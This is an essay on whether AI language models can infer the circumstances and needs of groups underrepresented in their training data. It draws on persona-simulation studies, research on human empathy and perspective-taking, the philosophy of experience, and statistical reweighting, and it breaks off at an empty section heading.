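# Can AI Models Infer the Lives of People Missing from Their Training Data?

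## What does the argument claim?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them for advice about money, health, work and family. These users are more varied than the people who wrote the training text. Some groups wrote far more of it than their share of the world's population would suggest, so the text is a skewed base. A group is unrepresented if its members wrote little or none of the text, even if outsiders have written about it at length.

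Researchers disagree about how much coverage matters, meaning the extent to which training data represent the people a model will serve. On one view, a capable model can work out the circumstances of people missing from the data from what it has learned about people in general, much as people try to do through empathy. Critics answer that a model that generalizes from skewed data also carries over the assumptions in that data.

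Suppose a herder who keeps her savings in animals and owes help to her kin asks an AI model whether she should sell half the herd and put the money in a bank. Even if its training data contains no text from anyone like her, the model can tell her a good deal that is true. Drought or disease can kill many animals at once, a herd is slow to sell when all the neighbours are selling too, and cash pays a hospital bill the same day. But the advice may also rest on unstated assumptions that savings belong to one person, that a bank is near, and that money in it is safe. Four of her cows might be on loan to a cousin who will feed her children if the rains fail. If she calls those cows in and sells them, she loses her claim to the cousin's help, and her bank balance will not show that loss.

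### How a model learns about people

In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, the model predicts each next word in a very large amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, and training lowers the average penalty. If 70 of every 100 passages with a certain beginning go on to mention a bank and 30 go on to mention cattle, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. So the target of pre-training is the distribution of what people have written, whether or not the writers were right about the people they described. Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), contrasted this with how a child learns language from people with whom she shares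 a world.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In one common form, people judge the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and that program's scores guide the model's training. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that AI systems already produced most of the data in this stage, and that the human contribution went into training the scoring program.

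A user can also steer a model without training it. Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as age, sex or country. Silicon sampling uses persona prompting to simulate survey respondents. It is appealing because fewer people answer surveys than in past decades and each completed interview costs more, as Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*.

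### The argument

The optimistic case runs as follows.

1. Human lives share structure. People everywhere face risk, scarcity, illness and obligations to others.
2. A capable model learns that structure, because it could not predict what people write without it.
3. An unrepresented life is a new combination of parts that the model already knows.
4. Therefore a model can infer what such a person needs without data from her or from anyone like her.

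Sutskever gave the clearest defence of the second and third steps in the same 2023 interview. He said that to predict the next word well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token" (a token is a word or a piece of one). People's thoughts, feelings and habits lie behind what they write, so he reasoned that a good enough predictor must have picked those up. It should then be able to guess what a person with "this characteristic and that characteristic" would do, even if no such person exists. He added that this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". His example was an imaginary person of exceptional insight, not a group missing from the data. His reasoning applies to the herder only if her life, like that imaginary person's, is a new mixture of familiar traits.

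Argyle and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to test something like this in *Out of One, Many*. They proposed the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human subpopulations. Their central claim was that such models contain "not just one bias, but many". If a model has absorbed each group's slant separately, a prompt that describes a member of a group should bring out that group's slant. They gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, the backgrounds of respondents to a long-running American election survey and compared the pattern of its answers with the pattern of the respondents' answers. In their hardest test, the prompt contained eleven of a person's survey answers and the model supplied a twelfth. The patterns matched well, though they compared only whole samples and made no claim about individuals.

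This supports the second premise for Americans, about whom the training text contains a lot of information, but it has little bearing on the third. Later tests have also been less favorable to the general idea. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared the accuracy of models with that of a baseline that predicts the same answers for every demographic group. Models beat the baseline in only seven of the 164 combinations tested, although in 134 they captured some of the differences between groups. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), respondents simulated by OpenAI's GPT 5.4 still "diverge meaningfully" from the human sample in a country that researchers seldom study.

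Engineers have meanwhile put the recombination idea into practice. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how the chip maker Nvidia assembles synthetic people from census and administrative statistics and uses them to produce fine-tuning data. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records, about one for each person alive, each with values for the same 1,290 attributes. In a controlled study of 400 trials, its simulated people correctly showed or suppressed an assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. That figure measures whether a persona follows its description, not whether the description fits a real person.

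### The reply

Critics can grant that human lives share structure, but they object to the word "parts" in the third premise. A model learns what counts as a part of a life, and how the parts act on one another, from the people who supplied the data. If "savings" in most of the text means an individual's money, then the model's concept of savings already includes a single owner. Combining it with "cattle" and "kin" yields a coherent description of a woman who may not exist, one who owns money in the form of cows and has relatives who want some of it.

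Mills and Sætra (2025) give a real parallel in *Algorithms in the room*. A government that offers indigenous groups money for damage to their land has assumed that land has a price, while the groups may hold that nature is valuable in itself. Better information about how much to offer would not correct the mistake of measuring the damage in money. The 1,290 attributes of *MatrAIx* raise the same difficulty on a large scale, because whoever wrote the list decided how people can differ, and the rules for which attributes go together also needed a source. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) finds the existing sources too fragmented to rebuild realistic, integrated people. One dataset may show how many people keep cattle and another how many support relatives, but neither shows how the two affect each other within a household.

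The reply also concerns who wrote the text. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out that online text rarely carries a label for its author's identity. Where a passage does name a group, an outsider may well have written it, so a prompt that names the group tends to produce outsiders' views of it. When they asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, the answer focused on "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is a sighted person's idea of what would matter. The same problem applies to the herder, because aid agencies, veterinary services and anthropologists write about people like her far more than such people write about themselves.

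Wang and colleagues also argue that the training objective itself favours the likelier answer and so erases differences within a group. Tshilidzi Marwala makes a similar case in the United Nations University's *The Limitations of Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Generative AI* (2024). ChatGPT had told him that his grandmother was his wife, and he attributes the error to texts linking public figures to their spouses more often than to their grandparents. This argument overstates the effect of the objective. In the example of the bank and the cattle, the penalty was lowest when the model kept the minority continuation at 0.3, so dropping it would have raised the penalty. The problem arises when the model must give one answer and has no specific information to base it on. Its best guess is then the common case, which is wrong for people whose lives are uncommon.

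An optimist can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that outsiders' texts contain facts as well as attitudes. Anthropologists have written at length about loans of cattle between kin, so a model may well have learned that savings can be shared. But the herder needs advice that reflects this even when she hasn't mentioned her cousin, and a model can learn a fact without using it by default (a default is what the model assumes about a user when nothing has been said). Sutskever himself had become more doubtful by November 2025, when he told Patel in a second interview that pre-training data is "the whole world as projected by people onto text" and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was speaking mostly of skills such as programming, so his remarks weaken the optimistic case but don't settle the question.

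### A strong and a weak version

Some people who defend the argument make the strong claim that a model needs no data from a group to serve it. Others make only the weaker claim that a model does not need data on every group.

The weak version of the argument is hard to deny. Ten traits with five possible values each allow almost ten million combinations, and twenty such traits allow about 95 trillion, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Any model that is useful to strangers therefore has to fill in combinations missing from its training data. Recent experiments also support the weak version. *PHORECAST* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on people's responses to public health messages can "generalize to unseen groups", among them women aged 25 to 34 and non-Christian men. For *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), researchers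 trained a small model to predict what people find offensive, leaving out groups that included Brazilians and everyone over 50. The model did about as well on the missing groups overall, though its probabilities fitted them less well.

None of this establishes the strong version of the claim. Women aged 25 to 34 were absent from only one fine-tuning dataset, and they have written a great deal of the text on the internet. Success with one missing group also doesn't justify confidence about another. A model can rely on what it learned from other groups if the missing group has the same kinds of people in different proportions, but that knowledge may mislead it if the same trait leads to different outcomes in the missing group.

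Many researchers who sound optimistic claim only the weak version. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis and colleagues (2025) say that simulated people can be "cautiously used for exploratory social research", such as pilot studies, but list generalization among five problems still to be solved. The strong version matters most when someone proposes using a model to represent people who are absent.

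### Where the information can be missing

"Missing from the data" can refer to three different places, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar gap is in pre-training text. In the 2023 Axios article *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior*, the psychologist Igor Grossmann said that models leave out people who "are less vocal" or do not use social media, along with many languages. More text written by herders would help fill this gap.

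Even if the pre-training text includes plenty of herders who explain why they do not sell, human feedback in fine-tuning might lead the model to use their knowledge less often, without removing it. If the people who judge the model's answers all have bank accounts, they may prefer the answer that recommends one, and training will push the model towards that answer. Wang and colleagues make no claim about training on human feedback, since they restrict their two arguments about training to models that learn by maximizing the likelihood of online text.

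A model's inferences also depend on what the user tells it. The herder left out the loan to her cousin, perhaps because everyone she knows would take it for granted, and no training text can tell a model about this cousin. Ku and colleagues showed how much a person's own answers can add when they predicted how individual Taiwanese voters responded to a 2024 election survey. Always guessing the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time. A simple statistical method that used only five background facts about each person reached 47.0%, and a more flexible one that also used 28 of the person's other answers reached 58.3%. The best of three language models, which also had those answers but no training on the survey, reached 52.1%. A label such as "woman, herder, aged 40" may add as little as those five background facts did. A model can ask for missing details, but it first needs some indication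 that relatives are relevant.

All three gaps are hard for outsiders to see. Mills and Sætra observe that someone who needs the tool because they know little about a group is "likely ill-equipped to spot AI inaccuracies". The herder herself could spot inaccuracies that an official consulting the model about herders could not, if the advice reaches her with its assumptions visible.

### Experience that nobody wrote down

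Some experience is missing because nobody recorded it. If anyone asked, a few sentences would be enough to describe what the herder's grandmother did in a bad drought, or which cousins repaid their loans. Interviews can fill this kind of gap in coverage.

Other experience may be hard to record. The herder may know by touch which cow will last through the dry season, but be unable to describe what she feels. If some knowledge is like this, it limits the optimistic argument and, equally, the hope that more data will close the gap, because text from well-covered groups lacks such knowledge too.

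*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports a test of 14 models that process both pictures and text. A written description of blurred sight had no effect on any of them. Blurring the photographs instead lowered accuracy in all 14, so the models could register blur. This is a small piece of evidence, and it does not show that words can never convey the experience. A fuller description might have worked, or the same description might have worked on a model with different training.

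## How well can people understand lives they have not lived?

Much of the optimistic case's appeal comes from a comparison with human empathy. People often give friends good advice about divorces and bereavements they have never been through themselves, so it seems odd to insist that an AI model needs data from every kind of person it helps. But the comparison supports the optimistic case only if people really are good at understanding lives they have not lived, and if a model does it in a similar way.

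Empathy can mean sharing someone's feelings or caring about them, and a person can do both and still be wrong about what the other person thinks or wants. The argument about AI models depends on accuracy, which researchers can check by asking that person.

### Simulation and theory

Adam Smith gave an early account of how people understand each other in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). We cannot feel another person's suffering through our senses, he argued, so we imagine ourselves in their situation and feel a weaker version of what we would feel there. On this view, the observer produces the feeling herself rather than catching it like an infection, a comparison AdamSmithWorks draws in *A Mother's Suffering through the Eyes of Adam Smith*.

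Philosophers revived the idea in the 1980s under the name of simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* defines it as predicting others by using the resources of one's own mind, typically by making decisions in a "pretend" context. Alvin Goldman, one of the theory's main defenders, borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two travellers reach the airport half an hour late for different flights. The first traveller's flight left on time, while the second's was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone says that the second traveller is more upset. Goldman thought it unlikely that people know a law about missed flights. He thought they imagine missing each flight, notice how they would react, and attribute that reaction to the traveller.

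According to the rival account, people do know something like a law. They have picked up a lot of general information about minds, for instance that a narrow miss hurts more than a wide one, and they apply it without being able to state it. Philosophers call this a tacit theory. Many now accept a mixture of the two accounts, and the psychologist Josef Perner, once a critic of simulation, came to defend one.

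Simulation leads to mistakes when the person simulating differs from the other person and forgets to adjust for it. Smith's example was a mother listening to her sick baby moan. Her idea of its suffering includes her own sense of its helplessness and her fear of what the illness may lead to, but the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. People who apply a theory make mistakes when its generalizations come from people unlike the one they are trying to understand.

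Persona prompting looks like simulation because the user supplies a pretend context and the model runs its ordinary process on it. Whether it counts as simulation depends partly on which version of simulation theory one accepts. Goldman held that simulators must already be able to recognize their own mental states. Robert Gordon, who introduced the theory in 1986, thought they could reason from inside another person's situation without first inspecting their own minds. Gordon's version seems easier for a model to satisfy.

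However, simulation gives people accurate answers because the person imagining and the person imagined have similar minds and bodies. A woman who imagines being thirsty draws on the same system that makes her thirsty. A language model has never been thirsty or in debt. It relies on regularities in what people have written about thirst and debt, and it applies them without stating them, which is close to what philosophers mean by a tacit theory. So in the source of its knowledge a model resembles the theory account more, even if its procedure looks like simulation. (If Sutskever is right that a good predictor of text picks up the thoughts behind it, the difference is smaller than it seems.)

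People who try to imagine someone else's experience tend to overestimate how much it resembles their own. A model has no life of its own to project, so its errors should lean towards the experiences of the people whose writing it learned from. It might therefore avoid some human mistakes, but if most of what it has read about an illness was written by healthy people, it may repeat their mistakes.

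### Does trying to imagine another person's view help?

People are often advised to imagine themselves in another person's place to understand that person better. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested this advice in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking*. They first described some of the tests to 336 people online, and about two thirds expected the advice to improve accuracy.

In the first fifteen experiments, people judged strangers. Some named the emotion in photographs of faces or postures, or chose the word that best described a pair of eyes. Others watched short videos and said whether a smile was genuine or whether a speaker was lying. The researchers told a randomly chosen group to adopt the perspective of the person shown, as if they were that person, and gave a control group no special instruction. Those who received the instruction reported trying harder to take the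 other person's view and took longer to answer, but they were slightly less accurate.

A photograph may give the imagination very little to work with, so in the next nine experiments the participants knew something about each other. Most were couples, or strangers who had just talked briefly, and they predicted each other's opinions or taste in activities, films, jokes or art. In one experiment, business students played the two sides of a performance review. The instruction again did not improve accuracy. Across all 25 experiments, the average score was 0.23 standard deviations lower with the instruction than without it, so a typical person who followed it would have done better than about 41% of the control group. The loss was small and inconsistent across experiments. In one of the three experiments on smiles, the instruction clearly helped.

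The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner questions. Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how the other would rate twenty statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements. These couples discussed the statements without using the scale, so the predictor still had to turn an opinion into a rating.

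| What the predictor did | Average error, in scale points | Correlation with partner's ratings | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all | 0.88 | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

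Imagining increased the average error by about 17% compared with the control group. Asking cut it by about 40%, which is unsurprising because the people who asked had heard the answers. Groups that asked about half the statements improved only on those statements and did no better than the control group on the rest. Knowing one thing about a person helps predict another only if the two are related, and the researchers had chosen statements whose answers were unrelated. Someone's opinion of London, for example, was little help in predicting her view of the police.

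All the groups greatly overestimated how many ratings they had predicted exactly (last column of the table). Their confidence hardly changed with their accuracy, so people's own sense of having understood someone is an unreliable guide to whether they have. The people who imagined their partner's day did worst and still thought they had two thirds of the ratings exactly right.

### When people do understand each other

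These experiments tested the effect of special encouragement to work out what other people felt and thought, so they don't show that empathy fails. The control groups were doing the same thing without that encouragement, and often did it well. They named about 19 of 24 emotions correctly from photographs of faces, where guessing would have given six, and found the right word for about 24 of 36 pairs of eyes, where guessing would have given nine. But they did no better than chance at detecting lies.

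Knowing the person also made a large difference. In one experiment, the same participants predicted the opinions of their partner and of a stranger they had just met. In the control group, the correlation between predicted and actual opinions was 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers. Predictions of strangers' taste in films were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.40 in another experiment, probably because the researchers had picked films aimed at men or at women, which made stereotypes a useful guide. A model that knows a user's demographic group is in roughly the same position as someone using a stereotype to judge a stranger, and it will do well where the group predicts the answer.

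Telling people to take another person's perspective may still have a use that the experiments did not measure. Eyal and colleagues suggest that it could remind politicians of what they already know about citizens before they propose a policy, without making that knowledge more accurate. A similar prompt might lead an AI model to use facts about shared herds that it has learned but does not apply by default, though the prompt could not supply facts the model never learned.

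The instruction did reduce one kind of error. In a puzzle about a girl whose violin someone moved while she was outside, people who took her perspective were less likely to expect her to look in its new place, which they knew and she did not. But relying less on one's own view improves accuracy only if the other person's view is different. In an earlier study of married couples that Eyal and colleagues cite, people would have predicted their spouses better by assuming complete agreement. Assuming that others are like oneself works well among similar people, but nobody has checked whether an unrepresented group is similar.

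Epley argues in *Be Mindwise* that the results are disappointing because people who imagine another's view combine what they would feel themselves with their stereotypes of the other person. If the stereotype is wrong, thinking harder makes matters worse. He and his colleagues simulated a dispute over shared fish stocks in which each participant represented a fishing group. Those who first considered what the other groups would think fair became more distrustful and planned to take more fish.

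When people did better, they usually had new information. Eyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants guessed how someone felt about a series of striking images. They were much more accurate when they saw the image than when they watched the person's face. Sharing the situation worked well there because the two people would react to it in much the same way. It works less well when they would react differently. For example, a sighted person who walks around a room blindfolded learns something about losing her sight, but little about being blind from birth.

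Epley also retells an American officer's story from Afghanistan. By the officer's estimate, his unit had spent about $2 million on billboards and banners with a number civilians could call to report Taliban fighters. Few called. The Americans assumed that people did not know the number or did not want to inform. When they asked, they learned that many had tried to call, but the Taliban shut down the phone masts before coming into town. This is one man's account, which Epley chose to make a point, but it is a good example of a failure that more feeling for the Afghans would not have prevented. The Americans lacked a fact about phones, much as an adviser may lack a fact about who owns the herder's cows.

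### Predicting life with a serious illness

Illness is a harder test than films or opinions, because healthy people are predicting a life they have not led. Dialysis patients, whose kidneys have failed, typically spend about three hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that cleans their blood. They also follow a strict diet and can drink very little. Most healthy people expect this to be miserable.

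Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, compared that expectation with patients' mood in daily life. They matched 49 patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried an electronic organizer that beeped at a random moment in each period of 90 minutes or two hours. At each beep, they rated how they had felt just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). This method avoids relying on patients' memories, which might make their lives seem better than they were.

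The patients' average was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The healthy participants then read a description of life on dialysis and estimated how they would feel after a year or more of it. Their estimates averaged −0.38, meaning they expected to feel bad more often than good, the opposite of the patients' actual experience. The description seems to have been fair, since patients who read it gave estimates close to those for their own typical week.

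The patients made a similar mistake about life without kidney disease. They estimated that they would average 1.16 if they had never had kidney trouble, well above what the healthy people recorded. They were about 49 years old and had been on dialysis for a little over three years on average, so most had presumably spent decades without it, yet they still misjudged the difference between the two lives.

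These figures call for some caution. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and the researchers had excluded people who were blind, deaf or illiterate, had dementia or did not speak English. However, Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to patients who declined, and they reported much the same mood as those who took part. Patients might also call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". The researchers doubted this, partly because they had found similar gaps with more precisely defined scales, but they could not rule it out. The sample was also too small to detect a difference much smaller than 0.23. These limitations would not easily explain a gap of more than a point between what healthy people imagined and what patients recorded.

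The most likely explanation is that healthy people underestimate how much patients adapt. When they picture dialysis, they think of the machine and the diet, and forget that they would get used to much of it. If so, a person or a model with general knowledge of how people adapt could do better than someone who relies on imagining dialysis. But that knowledge has to be accurate in some detail. In *Happily Hopeless*, Dylan Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients whose operation was permanent adapted, but those who might later have it reversed did not. The rule that people adapt to disability would have misled anyone advising the second group, and so would the natural guess that hope makes people happier.

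Doctors face a related problem when a patient can no longer speak for herself. They usually ask a surrogate, either a relative or someone the patient has named, to make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers test this by asking patients who can still decide what they would choose in various medical situations, and separately asking their surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with about 2,600 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

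The 68% figure is hard to interpret on its own, because if 68% of patients wanted the same treatment, a stranger could match it by always guessing that treatment. Still, relatives get about a third of these predictions wrong, and the decisions matter a great deal. The finding on earlier discussions also limits what we can conclude from the couples, who had discussed the exact statements only minutes before making their predictions. A general talk about someone's wishes, perhaps years earlier, may not answer a particular medical question.

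### Can some experience be understood only from within?

Better information could in principle reduce the errors described so far. But some philosophers argue that there are things an outsider cannot know, however much information they have. When considering what this means for AI advice, it helps to distinguish knowing how an experience feels from knowing what the person who has it needs.

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that no quantity of facts about the brain of a bat, which finds its way by sonar, would tell a person what it is like to be one. He thought a person can grasp such an experience only from a point of view similar to the bat's own. Someone can imagine hanging upside down and catching insects in their mouth, but that tells them only what it would be like for them to behave as a bat does. Nagel thought the same problem can arise between people,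 and wrote that the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth was closed to him as well.

Nagel's argument is about how experiences feel. He accepted that bats probably feel pain, fear and hunger, and that an outsider can tell this from their bodies and behaviour. Someone who protects bats needs to know when they breed and what disturbs their roosts, and can find out without sharing their experience. A model is presumably further from any human point of view than one human is from another. If so, Nagel's limit on knowing how another life feels applies to everyone the model advises, including the people who wrote most of its training data, so it is no reason to worry more about unrepresented groups.

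L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that change the person who has them. Her best-known example is having a first child. Someone who has never had a child cannot know what it will be like for her, and having one may also change what she cares about. Paul argues that such a person cannot choose in the usual way, by imagining each future and judging which she would prefer. Critics reply that she could ask parents who resemble her how it turned out. Paul answers that their reports describe how similar people tend to fare, not what having a child will be like for her.

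Paul, like Nagel, argues that there are limits to what one can know about a feeling in advance. Her argument also makes it harder to say what a person needs, because the person's wishes before a change may conflict with their wishes after it. Suppose the herder is considering a move to the town. Today she would hate to live without animals, but five years after moving she might be glad she left. An adviser who could predict both reactions perfectly would still have to decide which should count. The adviser could not settle this by collecting more data about herders who moved or by asking her today, though she has a better claim than the adviser to make the choice.

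Standpoint theory is more directly about needs. Nancy Hartsock based it in the 1980s on Marx's idea that workers can see things about an economy that its owners miss, and Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins developed it further. Collins wrote about Black women who worked as servants in white American households and saw those families up close without belonging to them. People with little power often have to learn how the powerful think to get by, while the powerful can manage without learning much about them. Most standpoint theorists add that people have to work for this understanding, by comparing experiences and finding what they have in common.

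If they are right, an outsider's first problem is that she does not know what to ask. Someone whose phone always works may never wonder whether the masts are on at night, and someone who has always owned her savings outright may not ask who else has a claim on a cow. Such gaps affect what an outsider knows of a person's needs more than what she knows of feelings. But in principle they can be closed. Once Afghans had explained about the masts, the Americans understood the problem as well as they needed to, and a herder can briefly explain a loan of cattle. So the theory gives a reason to expect that outsiders' texts will lack certain facts, but no reason to think a model could not learn them.

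Critics of standpoint theory point out that members of a group often disagree, and that people in any position miss some things. A herder may know nothing about deposit insurance or inflation, though either could determine whether a bank account is a good idea. These are fair objections to treating insiders as always right, but they don't much weaken the narrower claim that insiders notice things others miss.

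### Does helping someone require knowing how it feels?

An optimist can answer much of this by saying that helping people depends on knowing what they need. A midwife who has never given birth can deliver a baby safely. The mother in Smith's example was right that her baby needed care, even though she was wrong about what it felt. The healthy people in the dialysis study misjudged the patients' mood by a wide margin, but that does not mean they were wrong to think the patients needed dialysis.

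This reply works for much practical help, but less well when someone has to choose between two ways of living, because the right choice may depend on how each would feel. Riis and colleagues mention people with bowel disease who might refuse a useful operation because they overestimate how miserable they would be afterwards. An adviser who also overestimated the misery would reinforce their mistake.

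Even then, the adviser may not need to know what the experience is like from within. It could be enough to know how bad it is compared with the alternative, which patients can report. If a woman who has had both the illness and the operation says the illness was worse, an adviser who has had neither can pass that on. Such comparisons can be wrong, as the dialysis patients' inflated idea of life without kidney disease shows, but they are probably still a better guide than the guesses of people who have had neither condition. However, an adviser can pass on a comparison only if somebody has made it.

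Another exception is that some people want to talk to someone who has been through the same thing, which is partly why patients and bereaved parents form support groups. Being understood by such a person is part of what they need, and an AI model cannot offer that to anyone, however accurate it is. Accuracy may also not settle the separate question of whether it is right for an outsider to speak for others at all.

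### What the comparison with empathy supports

People often give useful help with problems they have never faced themselves. This counts against the objection that a model cannot help the herder because it has never kept cattle. The same objection would also rule out advice to the people best represented in the model's training data, since it has never held a mortgage or raised a child either.

But there is little evidence that a good enough reasoner can do without information from the people concerned. Couples who had been together for ten years became slightly worse at predicting each other when they tried to imagine their partner's perspective, and much better when they asked. Empathy is therefore weak support for the strong version of the optimistic argument, because people are good at it mainly in familiar situations, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

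Poor human performance does not show that models will do badly. A model may have been trained on thousands of accounts by dialysis patients, and might well predict their mood better than the healthy people did. But that advantage would come from the number of accounts, so it would shrink for groups who have written little. Researchers have begun to use interviews to measure how much it helps to give a model a person's own words.

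It is also unclear how far the human results extend to someone like the herder. Riis and colleagues paired people who were alike in most respects except health, and the healthy people were still wrong by more than a point on a five-point scale. Errors would plausibly be larger when almost everything differs at once, but neither study measured this, and some differences might matter very little. A model relies mostly on general knowledge about people, so its accuracy about the herder depends heavily on whether what is true of savings and debts among people with bank accounts is also true among people who keep their wealth in cattle.

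## When do conclusions from one group hold for another?

Statisticians face a similar question when they use a survey of one population to estimate something about another. Whether this works depends on how the two populations differ, and statisticians know the conditions fairly precisely.

Two groups have a composition difference if they contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind behaves the same way in both groups. They have a mechanism difference if the same trait or situation leads to different outcomes in the two groups. Simple arithmetic can correct for a composition difference, but correcting for a mechanism difference requires information from another source.

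### A worked example

Suppose a lender wants to know what share of a new group would accept a small loan, but has only surveyed another group, the base. In the base, 90% of people earn wages. Of these, 80% would accept the loan, compared with 30% of everyone else, so 75% would accept overall (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%). In the new group, only 20% earn wages.

If the groups differ only in the share of people who earn wages, the lender can keep the two acceptance rates and use the new group's share. Statisticians call this reweighting. The prediction becomes 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%, which is exactly right and 35 percentage points below the figure for the base. The share who earn wages is the only fact the lender needs about the new group.

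But the rates may be different in the new group. In the base, most people without wages might be students who worry about repaying. In the new group, they might be farmers who borrow before planting and repay after the harvest, while the few wage earners already owe as much as they can afford to repay. If 30% of the wage earners in the new group and 80% of the others would accept, the true figure is 70%.

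| | Earn wages | Wage earners who accept | Others who accept | Accept overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| New group, same rates | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| New group, opposite rates | 20% | 30% | 80% | 70% |

The lender's survey of the base would look the same in either case. Surveying another million people there would make the 80% and 30% estimates more precise, but wouldn't show which row describes the new group. To find that out, the lender could survey a random sample of 100 people from the new group. The sample's standard error, the typical size of a sampling error, would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, while the two possible answers, 40% and 70%, are 30 points apart. Even a sample of 20 would distinguish them about nine times in ten.

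With the opposite rates, reweighting also made the estimate worse. The uncorrected figure of 75% was, by luck, only 5 points off, while the corrected figure was 30 points off. An AI model could make the same mistake if it learned that a user has no wage and concluded that she would not want a loan.

### Differences that depend on the description

Whether a difference counts as composition or mechanism depends partly on how much detail we record about people. Suppose that among people without wages, the base has five students for every farmer, and that 20% of the students and 80% of the farmers would accept the loan. Together, 30% would accept, as in the example. If everyone without a wage in the new group is a farmer, 80% of them would accept. A lender who recorded only wages would see a difference in mechanism, while one who recorded occupations would see a difference in composition and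 could have predicted the 80% from the base.

This supports the optimist, because a fuller description of a person can make an impossible prediction easy. But the base must include some farmers, the lender must know who they are, and farmers in the two places must feel the same way about loans. The last condition may fail if, for instance, farmers in the base can irrigate their fields and those in the new group depend on rain. Recording irrigation as well might solve that, but nobody can tell from the base alone when the description is detailed enough.

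### An election forecast from video game players

Reweighting can work well under good conditions. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) used a poll that ran on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform for the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Of its 345,858 volunteer respondents, 93% were men and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 47% and 19% of voters. Without reweighting, their answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

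The respondents also gave their sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. These traits combine into 176,256 kinds of voter. There were only about two respondents per kind on average, and most respondents were young men, so a simple average within each kind would have been useless. The researchers fitted a formula that starts from a baseline and adds an adjustment for each trait, such as one for being a woman and one for being 65 or older. The formula shrinks an adjustment towards zero when it is based on few people. The estimate for an older woman with a degree in Ohio therefore draws on other older people, other women, other graduates and other Ohioans. The researchers then weighted each kind of voter by its share of the electorate in the 2008 exit polls, which had questioned about 100,000 people. Statisticians call this procedure multilevel regression and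 poststratification.

On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share was 0.6 points from the result. Half of the estimates for individual states were within 1.8 points. Women of 65 and over are about as unlike the typical Xbox player as a voter can be, yet the estimate of their support for Obama was 49.5%, against 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. (Exit polls are themselves surveys, so the comparison for a single group is less certain than the one for the whole country.)

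The formula did what the optimistic argument claims a model can do. It assembled kinds of people that were rare or absent in the data from traits it had met in others. Several things made this possible:

- The traits predicted the vote well, especially party and previous vote. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) lists such strong predictors first among the method's requirements.
- The exit polls gave a separate count of how common each kind of voter was.
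- Nearly every broad kind of voter was there in some number. Even 7% of this sample is about 24,000 women. Without any women, the method would have had no basis for an adjustment and would have treated them as men of the same age, party and so on.
- A Democratic woman who played on an Xbox had to vote much like one who did not.

The last condition was plausible, since everyone lived in one country and was choosing between the same two main candidates. But the researchers could not confirm it until the election. Andrew Gelman, one of the forecasters, conceded in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) that from the standpoint of random sampling a survey of volunteers "lacks a theoretical foundation". He added that his team's reported standard errors had no clear statistical interpretation.

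### How much is a very large sample worth?

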